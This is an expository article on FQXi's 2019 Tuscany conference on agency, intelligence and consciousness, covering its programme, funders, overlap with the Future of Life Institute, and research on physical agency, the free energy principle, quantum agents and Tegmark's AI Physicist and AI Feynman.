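# FQXi's 2019 Conference in Tuscany, "Mind Matters: Intelligence and Agency in the Physical World"

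## The conference, its speakers and its links to the Future of Life Institute

"Mind Matters: Intelligence and Agency in the Physical World" was the sixth international conference of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds and discusses research at the foundations of physics. It ran from 20 to 25 July 2019 at Il Ciocco, a mountain resort near Barga in Tuscany, and attendance was by invitation only. On its conference page, FQXi asked its members and guests to consider how agency, intelligence and consciousness relate to the world that physics, mathematics, computer science and biology describe. The guiding questions included how an agent can choose anything if natural law governs the world, which kinds and degrees of intelligence physics allows, and whether a rigorous theory could let people judge if other minds are conscious.

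According to FQXi's *Our Team*, the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the institute. They meant it to support work that ordinary funders tend to pass over. FQXi justifies this preference on the grounds that physics has steadily expanded into subjects people once assigned to philosophy or metaphysics, and it wants to pay for research at the front of that expansion.

Aguirre gave one reason for physicists to take an interest in minds that October on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, in an episode titled *Cosmological Koans* (2019). Classical physics, he said, could describe an object and the forces on it without mentioning an observer. Relativity made the observer relevant, because the length of time between two events depends on the observer's state of motion. Quantum mechanics gave the observer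 a larger role. On Aguirre's account, a quantum state is something like a list of questions that one could put to an object, some with definite answers and the rest with only probabilities. Someone or something must ask those questions, but quantum mechanics doesn't specify what qualifies as an observer. Aguirre's view was that physicists have no generally accepted answer, even on whether one electron can observe another or whether it takes a large group of them. A physics of agents and observers would provide an answer.

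### The Fetzer Franklin Fund

FQXi held the conference with the Fetzer Franklin Fund, which belongs to the John E. Fetzer Memorial Trust. It was part of a larger arrangement, which the Fund's announcement *2019 Intelligence in the Physical World* described as a strategic partnership with FQXi to pay for research on agency, intelligence and consciousness. The conference was organised around the same three concepts.

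The first round of grants, "Agency in the Physical World", came in 2018. Among other work, it supported a group trying to explain why agents tend to look classical when quantum physics applies at small scales, according to FQXi's *The Quantum Agent*. The second round, "Intelligence in the Physical World", followed in 2019, with US$1.5 million for nine projects. A review panel chose the winners and recommended them for payment through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Harvard's notice of the second call asked for research with broad implications for the "ultimate" nature of reality. It described the money as filling "a gap, not a shortfall" in conventional funding, meaning that the grants were for projects other funders would not consider, rather than projects that had merely run short of money.

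Several people on the Tuscan programme received these grants. FQXi lists agency grants from 2018 for the physicists Sean Carroll and Carlo Rovelli, and a 2019 intelligence grant for the philosopher Jenann Ismael. The quantum physicist Lídia del Rio received a grant in 2020 under a third programme, "Consciousness in the Physical World".

The Fetzer Franklin Fund, a sponsor of the conference, says that it seeks scientific views of reality that are "integrated and relational", and it asks whether science might unify matter, life and consciousness without reducing one to another. The list of talks gives little sign that this outlook tilted the programme against reductive accounts of the mind. The last session paired the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, on reconciling consciousness with physicalism (the view that everything is physical), with the physicist Markus Müller, on why people should reconsider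 idealism, which puts mind before matter.

### The programme

In FQXi's *Schedule*, the organisers planned eight themed sessions over four days, with 29 talks and seven panels, then two slots for short "lightning talks" and a closing session on the Thursday morning.

| Day | Session | Speakers | Panel question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Time and causality | Sean Carroll, Jayne Thompson, Jeff Tollaksen, Larissa Albantakis | Is time real? |
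| Sunday | Information and computation | Paul Davies, Fred Adams, David Wolpert, Dominik Šafránek | For what will quantum computers ever be useful? |
| Monday | Physics for agency | Carlo Rovelli, Alyssa Ney, Susanne Still | Intelligence + agency = free will? |
| Monday | Information, action and biology | Sara Walker, Chris Watkins, George Ellis | (no panel) |
| Tuesday | Quantum agents and minds | Seth Lloyd, Mile Gu, Adam Brown, Lídia del Rio | Can quantum theory consistently describe itself? |
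| Tuesday | Natural and artificial intelligences | Max Tegmark, Surya Ganguli, David Haussler, Karl Friston | Will we hit an AI singularity? |
| Wednesday | Physics and the mind | Susan Schneider, Scott Aaronson, Ian Durham | Can physics completely model the mind? |
| Wednesday | Consciousness and reality | Jenann Ismael, Joscha Bach, Markus Müller, David Chalmers | Does the universe require conscious observers? |

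Read in order, the sessions form an argument that starts with causation, because calling something an agent means crediting it with causing things. The organisers asked what it means for one event to cause another, and how that relates to the direction of time. Albantakis's title made the link to agency most directly, with the question of when an action is "caused from within".

The next topic was information. FQXi defined agency as the capacity to act on information, so a physical account of agency first needs a physical account of information. Sunday afternoon was set aside for the links between information, entropy (roughly, disorder) and the energy that computing uses. Wolpert was to speak on the thermodynamics of computation, Adams on its limits, and Šafránek on how to measure what an observer knows.

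Monday's two sessions then covered what conditions a system must meet to be an agent, how complex it must be, and what its surroundings must supply. The first session approached these questions through physics and philosophy. The second, later that morning, approached them through living things, with talks on the origin of biological order and on how complex evolved organisms can become.

Speakers on Tuesday morning considered whether quantum mechanics changes the understanding of agents. If agents are physical systems, quantum theory should apply to them too, including the physicists who use it, which is why the panel took up the question of the theory describing itself. Lloyd spoke about what quantum computation can and cannot contribute to general artificial intelligence, a subject that led into the afternoon session on machine learning and the brain. There, Tegmark spoke about building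 an "AI physicist" and Ganguli about how deep neural networks acquire concepts, while Haussler and Friston approached the topic from biology.

The programme did not turn to consciousness until Wednesday. Earlier sessions were about how physics could give rise to minds, but the final panel, in Wednesday's second session, was about whether physics itself needs minds. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, was scheduled to give the last talk, on the idea that consciousness plays a part in wave-function collapse. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, collapse is the change from several possible outcomes to one definite outcome.

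The grouping of topics was loose in places. Ismael's talk on the emergence of intelligence was in the session on consciousness and reality, and free will had a panel on Monday but also appeared in FQXi's description of Wednesday. Some panelists had no scheduled talk, including the physicists Raphael Bousso, Bernard Carr, Adrian Kent and Yasunori Nomura, the philosophers David Wallace and Eleanor Knox, and, for the question about an AI singularity, Andrew Briggs, Olaf Witkowski and Michael Vassar.

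The delegates were to split into breakout groups on Monday afternoon and Wednesday morning, at the same time as excursions ranging from rafting to wine tasting, and then report back to everyone over drinks or lunch.

### What had changed since 2016

FQXi gave artificial intelligence more attention in 2019 than at its 2016 conference in Banff, Canada, "If a Tree Falls: The Physics of What Happens and Who Is Listening". According to its list of *Talks & Extras*, the 2016 meeting opened with a panel on the "dirty secrets" of six fields. The computer scientist Bart Selman spoke on artificial intelligence, Chalmers on consciousness, and others on cosmology, quantum mechanics, quantum gravity and life. Most of the rest of the meeting dealt with observers and events in physics. In 2019, artificial intelligence had its own session and panel, as well as Lloyd's talk in another session.

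Consciousness also had a larger place in the program than in 2016, when it had a single session of three talks. One of those was by Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who developed integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form an integrated whole. Tegmark gave another, on integrated information in brains and machines. In 2019 the scheduled talk on the theory was Aaronson's, and its title referred to lessons from the theory's "failure". Tononi was not on the schedule, though his colleague Albantakis was.

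Agency was less of a departure from the 2016 meeting in Banff. The physicist Jim Crutchfield had spoken there on the "Thermodynamics of Agency", the same title Still used three years later, and Wolpert had described observers as systems that exploit information about their surroundings. The Tuscan meeting seems to have extended the 2016 question of who is observing to what such an observer can do.

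Chalmers made the boldest case for the move when he told an FQXi conference, "We won't have a theory of everything without a theory of consciousness." *Nautilus* printed the remark in a 2017 article that dated the conference to the previous summer, so he made it in Banff rather than Tuscany.

### The overlap with the Future of Life Institute

Some of the people behind this programme were also prominent in the debate over the dangers of AI. The closest connection is through FQXi's founders. Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* introduces Tegmark as a co-founder of both FQXi and FLI, and a speaker biography from the Metascience 2019 conference describes Anthony Aguirre the same way. The biography adds that Aguirre runs Metaculus, a website that gathers forecasts about science and technology. He was FQXi's associate scientific director at the time and is now president of its board.

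Of the two founders, only Tegmark is on the Tuscany schedule, with a talk and a seat on the final panel. Aguirre had spoken on the opening panel in 2016. He may still have attended in 2019, since all FQXi members were invited and could attend without speaking.

Chalmers is another link between the two circles. In *Conversations, debates, and panels*, he lists a recording from FLI's January 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. Tegmark chaired a panel there on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Chalmers sat on it with Selman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Ray Kurzweil, Sam Harris and Jaan Tallinn. Chalmers writes that "despite the cast, it didn't really work." Five months earlier, in Banff, Tegmark had given Chalmers and Rovelli two minutes' notice of a "reverse debate" on consciousness, which Chalmers lists as "Consciousness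 is Bullshit". Chalmers was almost convinced by what he was saying. Selman also spoke in Banff and at Asilomar, but he is not on the Tuscan schedule.

The links with FLI continued after the conference. Carroll was a guest on FLI's podcast in December 2020, in *Sean Carroll on Consciousness, Physicalism, and the History of Intellectual Progress*. Bach and Aguirre appeared on it together in April 2021, in *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics*, which covered topics from the physics of information to the path towards AI that shares human aims. At least ten people who had talks on the 2019 programme are now on FQXi's advisory council. Another member of the council, the astronomer Martin Rees, co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

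The two institutes drew on a common set of people, with Tegmark at the centre, but that does not make the conference an FLI event. FQXi named the Fetzer Franklin Fund as its collaborator, and FLI appears on neither the conference page nor the schedule. The subject matter also suggests that FLI did not shape the programme. None of the 29 titles mentions AI safety or AI risks, and the closest topic to FLI's concerns was a panel on the singularity.

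### What survives of the meeting

The earliest first-hand report of the conference is *Links, proofs, talks, jokes*, a blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson from the end of July 2019. He confirmed that he had given his talk under its scheduled title, posted his slides, and explained that the talk repeated criticisms of integrated information theory that he had published five years before. He also praised "thought-provoking" talks by Carroll, Chalmers, Tegmark, Lloyd, Rovelli and Friston, among others. No videos had been released yet.

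The rest of his report consists of two jokes, which he credited to conversations at the meeting. In the first, no one can hear you scream in Hilbert space, the mathematical space of quantum states, unless you scream the same way everywhere or split into copies that each scream differently. When the joke baffled readers, Aaronson called it a restatement of the no-cloning theorem, the rule that nothing can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. The second joke concerned the Born rule, which turns a quantum state into probabilities for what an experimenter will see. Strictly speaking, the Schrödinger equation, which governs how the state changes, does not imply that rule, but Aaronson wrote that if a crowd at a rally began chanting for the Born rule, the equation would smile and wait for the chant to die down. The jokes suggest that people at the conference also discussed the old puzzles of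 quantum mechanics between sessions.

Some of the talks later appeared as videos. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit, reposted two, *Joscha Bach — Reconciling consciousness with physicalism* and *Sean Carroll on Causality and the Arrow of Time*, and both titles match the schedule. FQXi's forum has Brown's talk on agency and quantum mechanics, and one by Kent on testing whether consciousness plays a part in quantum collapse. The schedule lists Kent only as a panellist, so he probably spoke in one of the lightning slots, for which FQXi printed no names.

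Schneider, a philosopher, was scheduled to speak on "design ceilings" in enhancing the human mind. Her website links to a podcast made from her July FQXi talk, under the title "Designing the Mind". These recordings and Aaronson's report confirm that ten of the 29 scheduled talks took place. FLI's October 2019 podcast with Aguirre is not part of this record, because its subject is his book and FLI's list of the topics discussed does not include the conference.

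A recording of Chalmers's talk also survives, but in his list of *Video: lectures* he describes it as "so rushed that it is probably incoherent". He had given a much longer version a few weeks earlier at a consciousness conference in Interlaken, Switzerland. That recording is the better guide to the argument, which he developed with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen.

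## Agency and how a physical system can act on information

FQXi used a broad definition of agency, the capacity to act on information. A thermostat seems to have this capacity, since it senses the temperature and turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. So do a bacterium that swims towards food and a chess program that reads a position and chooses a move. Few people would say that all three are agents in the same sense.

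One way to distinguish physical systems that act on information is to ask whether they compare possible futures. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, borrow a scale from a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A thermostat is at the bottom because it applies a fixed rule to its current reading. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been is a step higher. A robot taxi that scores several routes for time, cost and comfort, then takes the best, is near the top. A chess program belongs near the taxi, while a bacterium following a chemical trail is much closer to the thermostat.

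Another way to rank systems by agency is to ask whether they have anything at stake. A bacterium may starve if it swims the wrong way, while losing a game doesn't threaten a chess program's existence. The bacterium ranks first by this test, so the ranking depends on the test used, and the speakers in Tuscany chose different ones.

Neither test measures intelligence, the ability to learn, predict and solve problems. The chess program has plenty of intelligence in one narrow field, but its only aim is the one its programmers gave it. Free will is a separate question, about whether a choice was really up to the agent, and Adlam and colleagues leave it out of their definition. Their agents may deliberate deterministically or with some chance involved, but may not choose entirely at random.

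### Albantakis on actions that come from within

A thermostat's actions are determined by its sensor. Larissa Albantakis, who also works on integrated information theory, wanted to measure how far an action comes from inside the agent rather than from its sensory input. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Albantakis co-authored the paper, and her talk had the same title.

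The researchers evolved simulated creatures, which they call animats, to play a simple game. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid, 35 units by 16, while blocks fall towards it one at a time. It must catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has at most eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The game came in three versions:

- **Baseline:** catch blocks of size 1 and avoid size 3, with two sensors.
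- **One sensor:** the same task with only the left sensor.
- **Hard task:** catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3, with two sensors.

For each version, 50 separate populations of 100 animats evolved for 30,000 generations.

To explain a move, the researchers searched for the group of sensors and hidden nodes whose state one time step earlier was most strongly indicated by the motors' state, and they measured the strength of that link in bits. When one animat moved right, for example, its first motor was off because its second sensor and one hidden node had both been on, a link of 1.415 bits. The first sensor was connected to both motors but played no part in that move. The researchers then looked for the causes of those causes, for up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained. The surroundings drove the action if this chain soon ended at the sensors, and the action came largely from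 within the animat if the chain kept running through hidden nodes.

Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations reached a success rate of 80%, compared with 49 for the baseline and 48 for the hard task. In those 11, hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes than in the baseline, both one step back and along the whole chain. The animats seem to have made up for the missing sensor with memory. The hard task also produced longer and more complex chains than the baseline, but it did not make behaviour more self-driven. The hidden nodes' share was no larger, because these animats also relied more on their sensors.

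The wiring into the motors barely differed between versions, so a wiring diagram alone would have missed much of this. However, the researchers decided in advance which nodes made up the agent, which is a gap in the method if it is used to define agency. Juel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a stricter definition, under which an agent must maintain its own boundary as well as originate its own actions. A bacterium seems a good candidate because it builds its own membrane. A chess program seems a weaker one because engineers drew its boundary, even though it may have long internal chains of causes.

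### Rovelli on information that matters to its owner

FQXi posted a video of Carlo Rovelli's talk, "What Does Meaning Mean in the Natural World?" He had already published a definition of meaning in *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (Rovelli, 2016), which begins with plain correlation. Suppose that one system has *a* possible states and another has *b*, but only *c* of the *a* × *b* combinations can occur. Each system then has log₂(*a* × *b*) − log₂(*c*) bits of information about the other. For example, each end of a compass needle can be north or south, but physics allows only two of the four combinations, so each end carries one bit of information about the other.

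Correlations like this are everywhere, and most of them mean nothing to anyone. Rovelli proposes that a correlation has meaning for an organism when it affects the organism's chance of survival. His test, which he took from a model by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, compares the probability that the organism dies within a certain time before and after the correlation is scrambled, with everything else unchanged. Rovelli calls the increase in that probability the significance of the information.

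Suppose a bacterium is equally likely to have food on its left or its right, and starves if it swims the wrong way. If its internal state always matches the side the food is on, it never starves. If the match is random, it starves half the time. This one bit of information therefore has a significance of one half. When there is food on both sides, making the match random does no harm and the significance drops to zero, though Rovelli still counts the information as indirectly meaningful because it could save the bacterium when food is scarcer. The definition also allows information to be false, as when the bacterium's state sends it left and the food is on the right.

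On this account, a thermostat's reading means nothing to the thermostat, because the device lasts just as long if the reading is wrong. The account is weakest in how it distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. Rovelli counts a system as living if it uses energy to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings, a criterion he admits choosing "with quite a degree of arbitrariness". He claims only to have found the first link between physics and the mind. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he extends the idea from a cell finding sugar to a person finding a restaurant, arguing that both depend on a physical correlation between something inside the cell or person and something outside.

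Rovelli also argued in Tuscany that agency is closely tied to the direction of time, according to FQXi's podcast listing *How do we make decisions?* In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) traced that link to thermodynamics. An agent's choice seems to add new information to the world, and he identified the growth of entropy as the source of that information.

### Still on the cost of memory

If agency depends on thermodynamics, then acting on information should require energy. Susanne Still's talk, "Thermodynamics of Agency", shared its title with her FQXi grant. FQXi's summary of the grant starts from the premise that observers change the world as they learn about it.

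The central inequality in this line of work comes from "Thermodynamics of Prediction", a 2012 paper by Still, David Sivak, Anthony Bell and Gavin Crooks. They considered a system whose state retains some memory of its changing environment's past. Some of that memory helps to predict what the environment will do next, and the rest is useless for prediction. The inequality sets a minimum on the energy the system must waste as heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit of useless memory.

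An efficient system should therefore remember only what helps it predict. A bacterium uses energy to keep a record of where food was before the current shifted, but gains nothing from it. This gives a physical reason for memory and prediction to go together, but it doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. The same minimum applies to any system driven by its surroundings, whether or not the result matters to it, and real organisms may waste far more energy than the minimum. Still (2021) lists another FQXi grant on her CV, with Sivak and John Bechhoefer, to study real versions of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that turns information about molecules into useful work.

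### Friston's free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston went further and argued that anything that persists must in some sense predict its surroundings. His talk in Tuscany was called "I am therefore I think", a title he also used for part of a 2019 lecture elsewhere. In the abstract for that lecture, *Bayesian mechanics and the free energy principle*, he writes that if a system exists, its internal states must encode probabilistic beliefs about the outside world. He explained the reasoning at length to Sean Carroll in the podcast episode *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy*.

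The argument starts with a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. The blanket has sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. His standard example is a cell's surface.

A system that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. A person's body temperature, for instance, stays within a few degrees. Sensations that are improbable for such a system are "surprising" in a technical sense, so the system must keep its surprise low on average to last.

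Calculating surprise directly is usually too hard, because the system would have to weigh every possible cause of what it senses. It can use free energy instead, which is easier to calculate. Free energy equals the surprise plus a penalty for the gap between the system's current beliefs and the best beliefs it could hold given the evidence. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and a system that lowers its free energy lowers the upper limit on its surprise.

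A system can lower free energy through perception, which changes its beliefs to fit its sensations, or through action, which brings about the sensations its beliefs predict. On Friston's account, people raise an arm by predicting how a raised arm would feel, and their reflexes then move the arm to match the prediction.

Friston says that some creatures also predict how their actions will affect free energy in future, and so look for information that will reduce their uncertainty. This is his answer to the objection that a creature that hates surprise should sit in a dark room and never leave. In an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, he said that the first thing a creature that seeks information would do in a dark room is turn on the lights. A thermostat reduces the gap between the temperature and its set point, but it doesn't plan. Friston told Carroll that there may be no sharp line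 between systems that plan and systems that don't, just as no particular grain turns sand into a heap.

A more serious complaint is that the principle fits almost anything. The blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* contrasts it with the narrower idea that one system in the mammalian brain carries out approximate Bayesian inference, meaning that it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Unlike the free energy principle, that idea could turn out to be false. A comment on the post adds that if the principle holds for every organism, including one too simple to learn, then it can't imply that bacteria learn.

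Friston largely accepts the point about falsifiability. A listener's comment on Carroll's episode quotes him, by way of Wikipedia, comparing the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which "cannot be falsified" either. One can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present it as a method for emulating how things behave. Scientists can test only the specific models they build with the method, by comparing them with brain data.

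This is a fair defence of the principle as a tool, but it weakens the slogan "I am therefore I think". If the mathematics only lets scientists describe a system as having beliefs, then existing doesn't show that the system has any. Friston makes the weaker claim in one version of his abstract, on a Fields Institute page, which says that a system's internal states "can be described as encoding" beliefs. The other version says "must encode". Friston also told Carroll that candle flames have no Markov blanket, and called such cases an outstanding challenge for the principle.

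### The panel on free will

FQXi listed Jenann Ismael as moderator of the panel "Intelligence + Agency = Free Will?" and Sara Walker, David Haussler, David Wallaczek and Carroll as panellists. No record of what they said has been found.

The robot taxi predicts, solves problems and acts on information, so if the sum in the title is right, it has free will. Anyone who disagrees has to say what it lacks. Among the philosophers whom Adlam and colleagues cite, Harry Frankfurt stresses the ability to reflect on one's own motives, while John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons and respond to them. Engineers might build either ability into a machine. Other philosophers hold that a free choice requires more than one physically possible future, which greater intelligence could not provide.

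Outside the conference, Friston told Carroll that choosing one action out of many must have something to do with free will, but only for systems with beliefs about the future, which rules out the thermostat. At the conference, Ian Durham presented a mathematical model that treats freedom as a matter of degree, according to FQXi's *Measuring Free Will*. In a separate seminar, *Agency through Physical Lenses*, Ismael tied the emergence of agents to the thermodynamic difference between past and future, much as Rovelli had.

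### Whether an agent could be purely quantum

The agents discussed so far all store their information classically. In her talk, "Modelling physical agents with a quantum computer", Lídia del Rio asked what happens when an agent's memory is a quantum system. Del Rio (2022) explains the motive in the abstract of a later lecture, *Toys can't play*, arguing that a theory that claims to be universal should describe observers, too, as physical systems, with memories that hold what they have learned.

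The closest published work is *Thought experiments in a quantum computer* (2022), by Nurgalieva, Mathis and colleagues, including del Rio, which presents a program for simulating puzzles such as Wigner's friend. In that puzzle, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and sees one result, while Wigner, outside, describes the friend and the particle together as a combination of several results. Users of the program choose how each agent reasons and which interpretation of quantum theory it applies. The program lists the agents' conclusions and checks whether they are compatible.

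Researchers have since run more elaborate agents on an IBM quantum computer. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026), the "friend" is a circuit that stores its results and, in the most advanced version, uses quantum probabilities to bet on what it will observe next. Results from every version violated a "Local Friendliness" inequality. Roughly, results must satisfy this inequality if each observed outcome is a fact for everyone and choices have no influence faster than light. The physical significance of the violation depends on whether such a small circuit counts as an observer, and the paper calls its agents only "agent-like".

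*Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (2020) argues that if quantum theory applies at every scale, fully quantum agents are possible in principle, for example as advanced quantum computers with quantum sensors. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell disagree.

Their first premise is a demanding definition of an agent as a system that builds a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of different actions, and reliably carries out the best one.

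The second premise defines "purely quantum." Everyday objects constantly interact with their surroundings, and this process, known as decoherence, singles out one set of alternatives, such as definite positions. A purely quantum system has no such preferred set, and Adlam and colleagues mostly assume that its environment has none either.

The third premise is the no-cloning theorem. A machine that correctly copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ turns the combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩, because quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately. Two true copies would also include the cross terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the machine correctly copies only |0⟩ and |1⟩.

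The fourth premise is that agents must be able to copy information. To model its surroundings, an agent must copy information from them. Swapping an outside state into its memory would remove that state from the surroundings, so the model would describe something no longer there. To deliberate, the agent must also copy the model for each action it considers, because if it tried two actions at once on a single copy, it couldn't tell which result came from which action.

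The last premise covers an agent that lives among unlimited identical copies. The agent can test every action, but it still can't reliably choose the best one, because a quantum process can't turn a comparison between arbitrary states into a clean decision. Adlam and colleagues give an example in which the agent wants to produce |0⟩ and can either leave the state it finds alone or flip it. Left alone, the state would pass as |0⟩ with a probability of 0.75. Their circuit for choosing between the two actions succeeds with a probability of only about 0.625, so the agent would do better to always leave the state alone.

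Imperfect copies help only a little. The best machine for making two copies from one original produces copies that match it with a score of 5/6, and the score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A random guess averages 1/2. Adlam and colleagues tested four circuits on 26 states and found that they averaged roughly 2/3 at reaching the target, but left open whether a better design exists.

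They conclude that agency needs classical resources, above all a preferred set of states that an agent can copy freely. With such a set, their circuits choose perfectly. FQXi had paid a group to study why agents tend to look classical, and this conclusion offers one answer. It doesn't rule out agents in a fully quantum universe, since decoherence supplies the preferred set for large objects. It also doesn't rule out agency in a quantum computer whose human users prepare its inputs in a known form, though the users then provide part of what makes it an agent.

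The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Adlam and colleagues note that a system that makes a single calculation, with no alternatives to compare, needs no copying and could be purely quantum. Their argument would therefore not apply to a quantum thermostat, which would still count as an agent under FQXi's broader definition.

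## Intelligence in machines and the panel on an AI singularity

On Tuesday afternoon the conference moved from what makes a system an agent to how machines learn, and whether people can understand what the machines have learned. Tegmark spoke first. His slides, *Steps toward building an AI physicist*, begin with AI's successes, including programs that could diagnose eye diseases and some cancers about as well as specialists. He then wrote why he was worried: "Risky to install impactful AI systems that we don't understand!" He called the remedy "intelligible intelligence", meaning AI whose workings people can follow.

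Tegmark explained the worry more fully at MIT the following May, in a talk called *AI for physics & physics for AI* (2020). He gave examples of systems people had installed without understanding them well enough: software in American courts that turned out to be racially biased, the automated system on Boeing's 737 MAX, and a trading program at Knight Capital that lost $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. He wanted people to understand a system well enough to have a reason to trust it, not just to have a program that could talk a patient through a cancer diagnosis.

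Both talks used the example of a neural network that had learned to play an Atari game. Tegmark could print all 867,488 of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but he could learn nothing useful from them about how the network played or when it might fail.

Tegmark wrote in his slides that "the power of deep learning comes not from inscrutability but from differentiability". A network's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so a computer can calculate which small adjustment to each parameter would reduce the error. Training can then move steadily towards a good solution instead of guessing among an enormous number of possibilities. Tegmark argued that something much simpler might therefore do the same job.

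A short formula might replace a neural network for some jobs, but not for all of them. A planet's orbit follows a short formula, but there may be none for recognising a face. One of the successes on Tegmark's slides was AlphaFold, a large neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold did not reduce protein folding to an equation, but it won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Spiropulu and Neven (2026) note in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*.

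### The AI Physicist

Tegmark's first attempt at intelligible intelligence was the AI Physicist, which he built with his graduate student Tailin Wu and modelled on how physicists work (Wu and Tegmark, 2019, *Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning*). It learns several small theories, each covering only part of the data, much as Galileo studied a lamp swinging in Pisa cathedral without also trying to predict the sounds or the light in the building.

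Each theory has two parts. One predicts the next observation from the last few, and the other estimates whether the theory applies to the current situation. For instance, a theory of falling might apply only when a ball isn't touching anything.

Wu and Tegmark changed how the program scores errors so that the theories would specialise. Suppose two theories have errors of 1 and 100 on the same data point. An ordinary average would reward the program most for improving the worse theory. They used the harmonic mean instead, which is about 1.98 here. Halving the larger error lowers it only to 1.96, but halving the smaller one lowers it to about 1. The program therefore gains most by improving each theory where it already does best.

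The program also selects for simplicity, which it measures by description length, the number of bits needed to write down a theory and record its errors. If training produces the number 1.4999917, the program checks whether 3/2 fits equally well. By Wu and Tegmark's formulas, 3/2 takes 3 bits, while an arbitrary number of that size takes about 33 bits at their usual precision. The program stores successful theories in a "theory hub", tries them first in new environments, and merges similar ones into a more general theory with adjustable parameters.

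Wu and Tegmark tested the program on simulated worlds with different laws of motion in different places. In one that Tegmark showed at MIT, a ball moved through four regions: one with a spring-like force, one with gravity, one with an electromagnetic field and one with no force. Given only the ball's coordinates, the program worked out the number of regions, their locations and the law in each. Across the tests, its squared errors were typically about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary neural network of similar complexity.

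These worlds suited the program because Wu and Tegmark had built them from the kind of simple laws it looks for. Tegmark told the MIT audience that "we kind of cheated" by supplying coordinates, since a person had already decided what was worth measuring. He later worked with another student, Silviu-Marian Udrescu, on a program that found useful coordinates in raw video, even when a simulated lens distorted the picture. Wu and Tegmark called the AI Physicist's goal "quite limited" and thought matching human physicists would be almost as hard as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can.

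### AI Feynman

The rest of Tegmark's talk was about AI Feynman, his and Udrescu's program for harder formulas. It does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that matches a table of numbers. Johannes Kepler did this by hand, working on measurements of Mars for four years before finding that its orbit was an ellipse.

A computer could try every formula in order of length, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark's slides estimate that a blind search for Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot object would take about 10¹⁷ years, or ten million times the age of the universe. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) report in *AI Feynman* that their program found it in 22 seconds. The program was faster because formulas in physics usually have features that shrink the search, such as consistent units, symmetries and parts that can be solved separately.

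The slides work through Newton's law of gravitation. The program receives a table with nine input variables: the gravitational constant *G*, two masses, and three coordinates for each mass. The formula it has to find is

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

1. The program uses the units to replace the nine variables with six ratios: *a* = m₂/m₁, *b* = x₂/x₁, *c* = y₂/x₁, *d* = y₁/x₁, *e* = z₂/x₁ and *f* = z₁/x₁. After division by Gm₁²/x₁², the force becomes a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²].
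2. It trains a neural network to imitate this unknown function, then experiments on the network. Adding the same amount to *c* and *d* doesn't change the output, so only their difference matters, and the program replaces them with *g* = c − d. It does the same for *e* and *f*, with *h* = e − f. Four variables remain.
3. More experiments show that the function is a product of two parts that share no variables, *a* and 1 / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²]. The program splits the problem in two.
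4. The first part is trivial. Turning the second upside down gives a simple polynomial, which the program finds by standard methods.

The second step uses a neural network to estimate missing values, because the table almost never contains the exact pairs of points that a symmetry test requires. The network remains opaque, but the program discards it after finding the formula, which a person can check directly. This is the best illustration of Tegmark's claim about differentiability, since an opaque network helps to produce a formula that people can understand.

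Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. According to the slides, it found all 100, while Eureqa, the best earlier program, found 71. On 20 harder equations from graduate textbooks, it found 18 and Eureqa found 3. The published paper gives the same scores, except that its conclusions give Eureqa 68% on the first set instead of 71%.

The second comparison is fairer because Udrescu and Tegmark tuned their program on the 100 Feynman equations and chose the other 20 only after they had finished. They also tried a set of rather arbitrary formulas from another researcher's work, on which AI Feynman's success rate fell to 66.7%, against 48.9% for Eureqa. Those formulas mostly lack the symmetries and separable parts that the program exploits, so its advantage depends on new equations in physics having them too.

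According to the slides, each equation took between ten seconds and an hour, but the published results list about 100 minutes for the law of gravitation and nearly two hours for a formula about interfering light waves. The law of gravitation also needed a million data points, although 82% of the Feynman equations needed only ten.

Noise was a greater problem. When Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors of 0.01% to the output, the program still solved 95% of the equations. With errors of 1%, it solved 40%, according to the slides. They give the figure as "almost half" in the paper's results section, but write in its conclusions that the program could still solve most equations with about that much noise, which seems too generous. The input variables had no noise, and every table came from a formula the researchers already knew.

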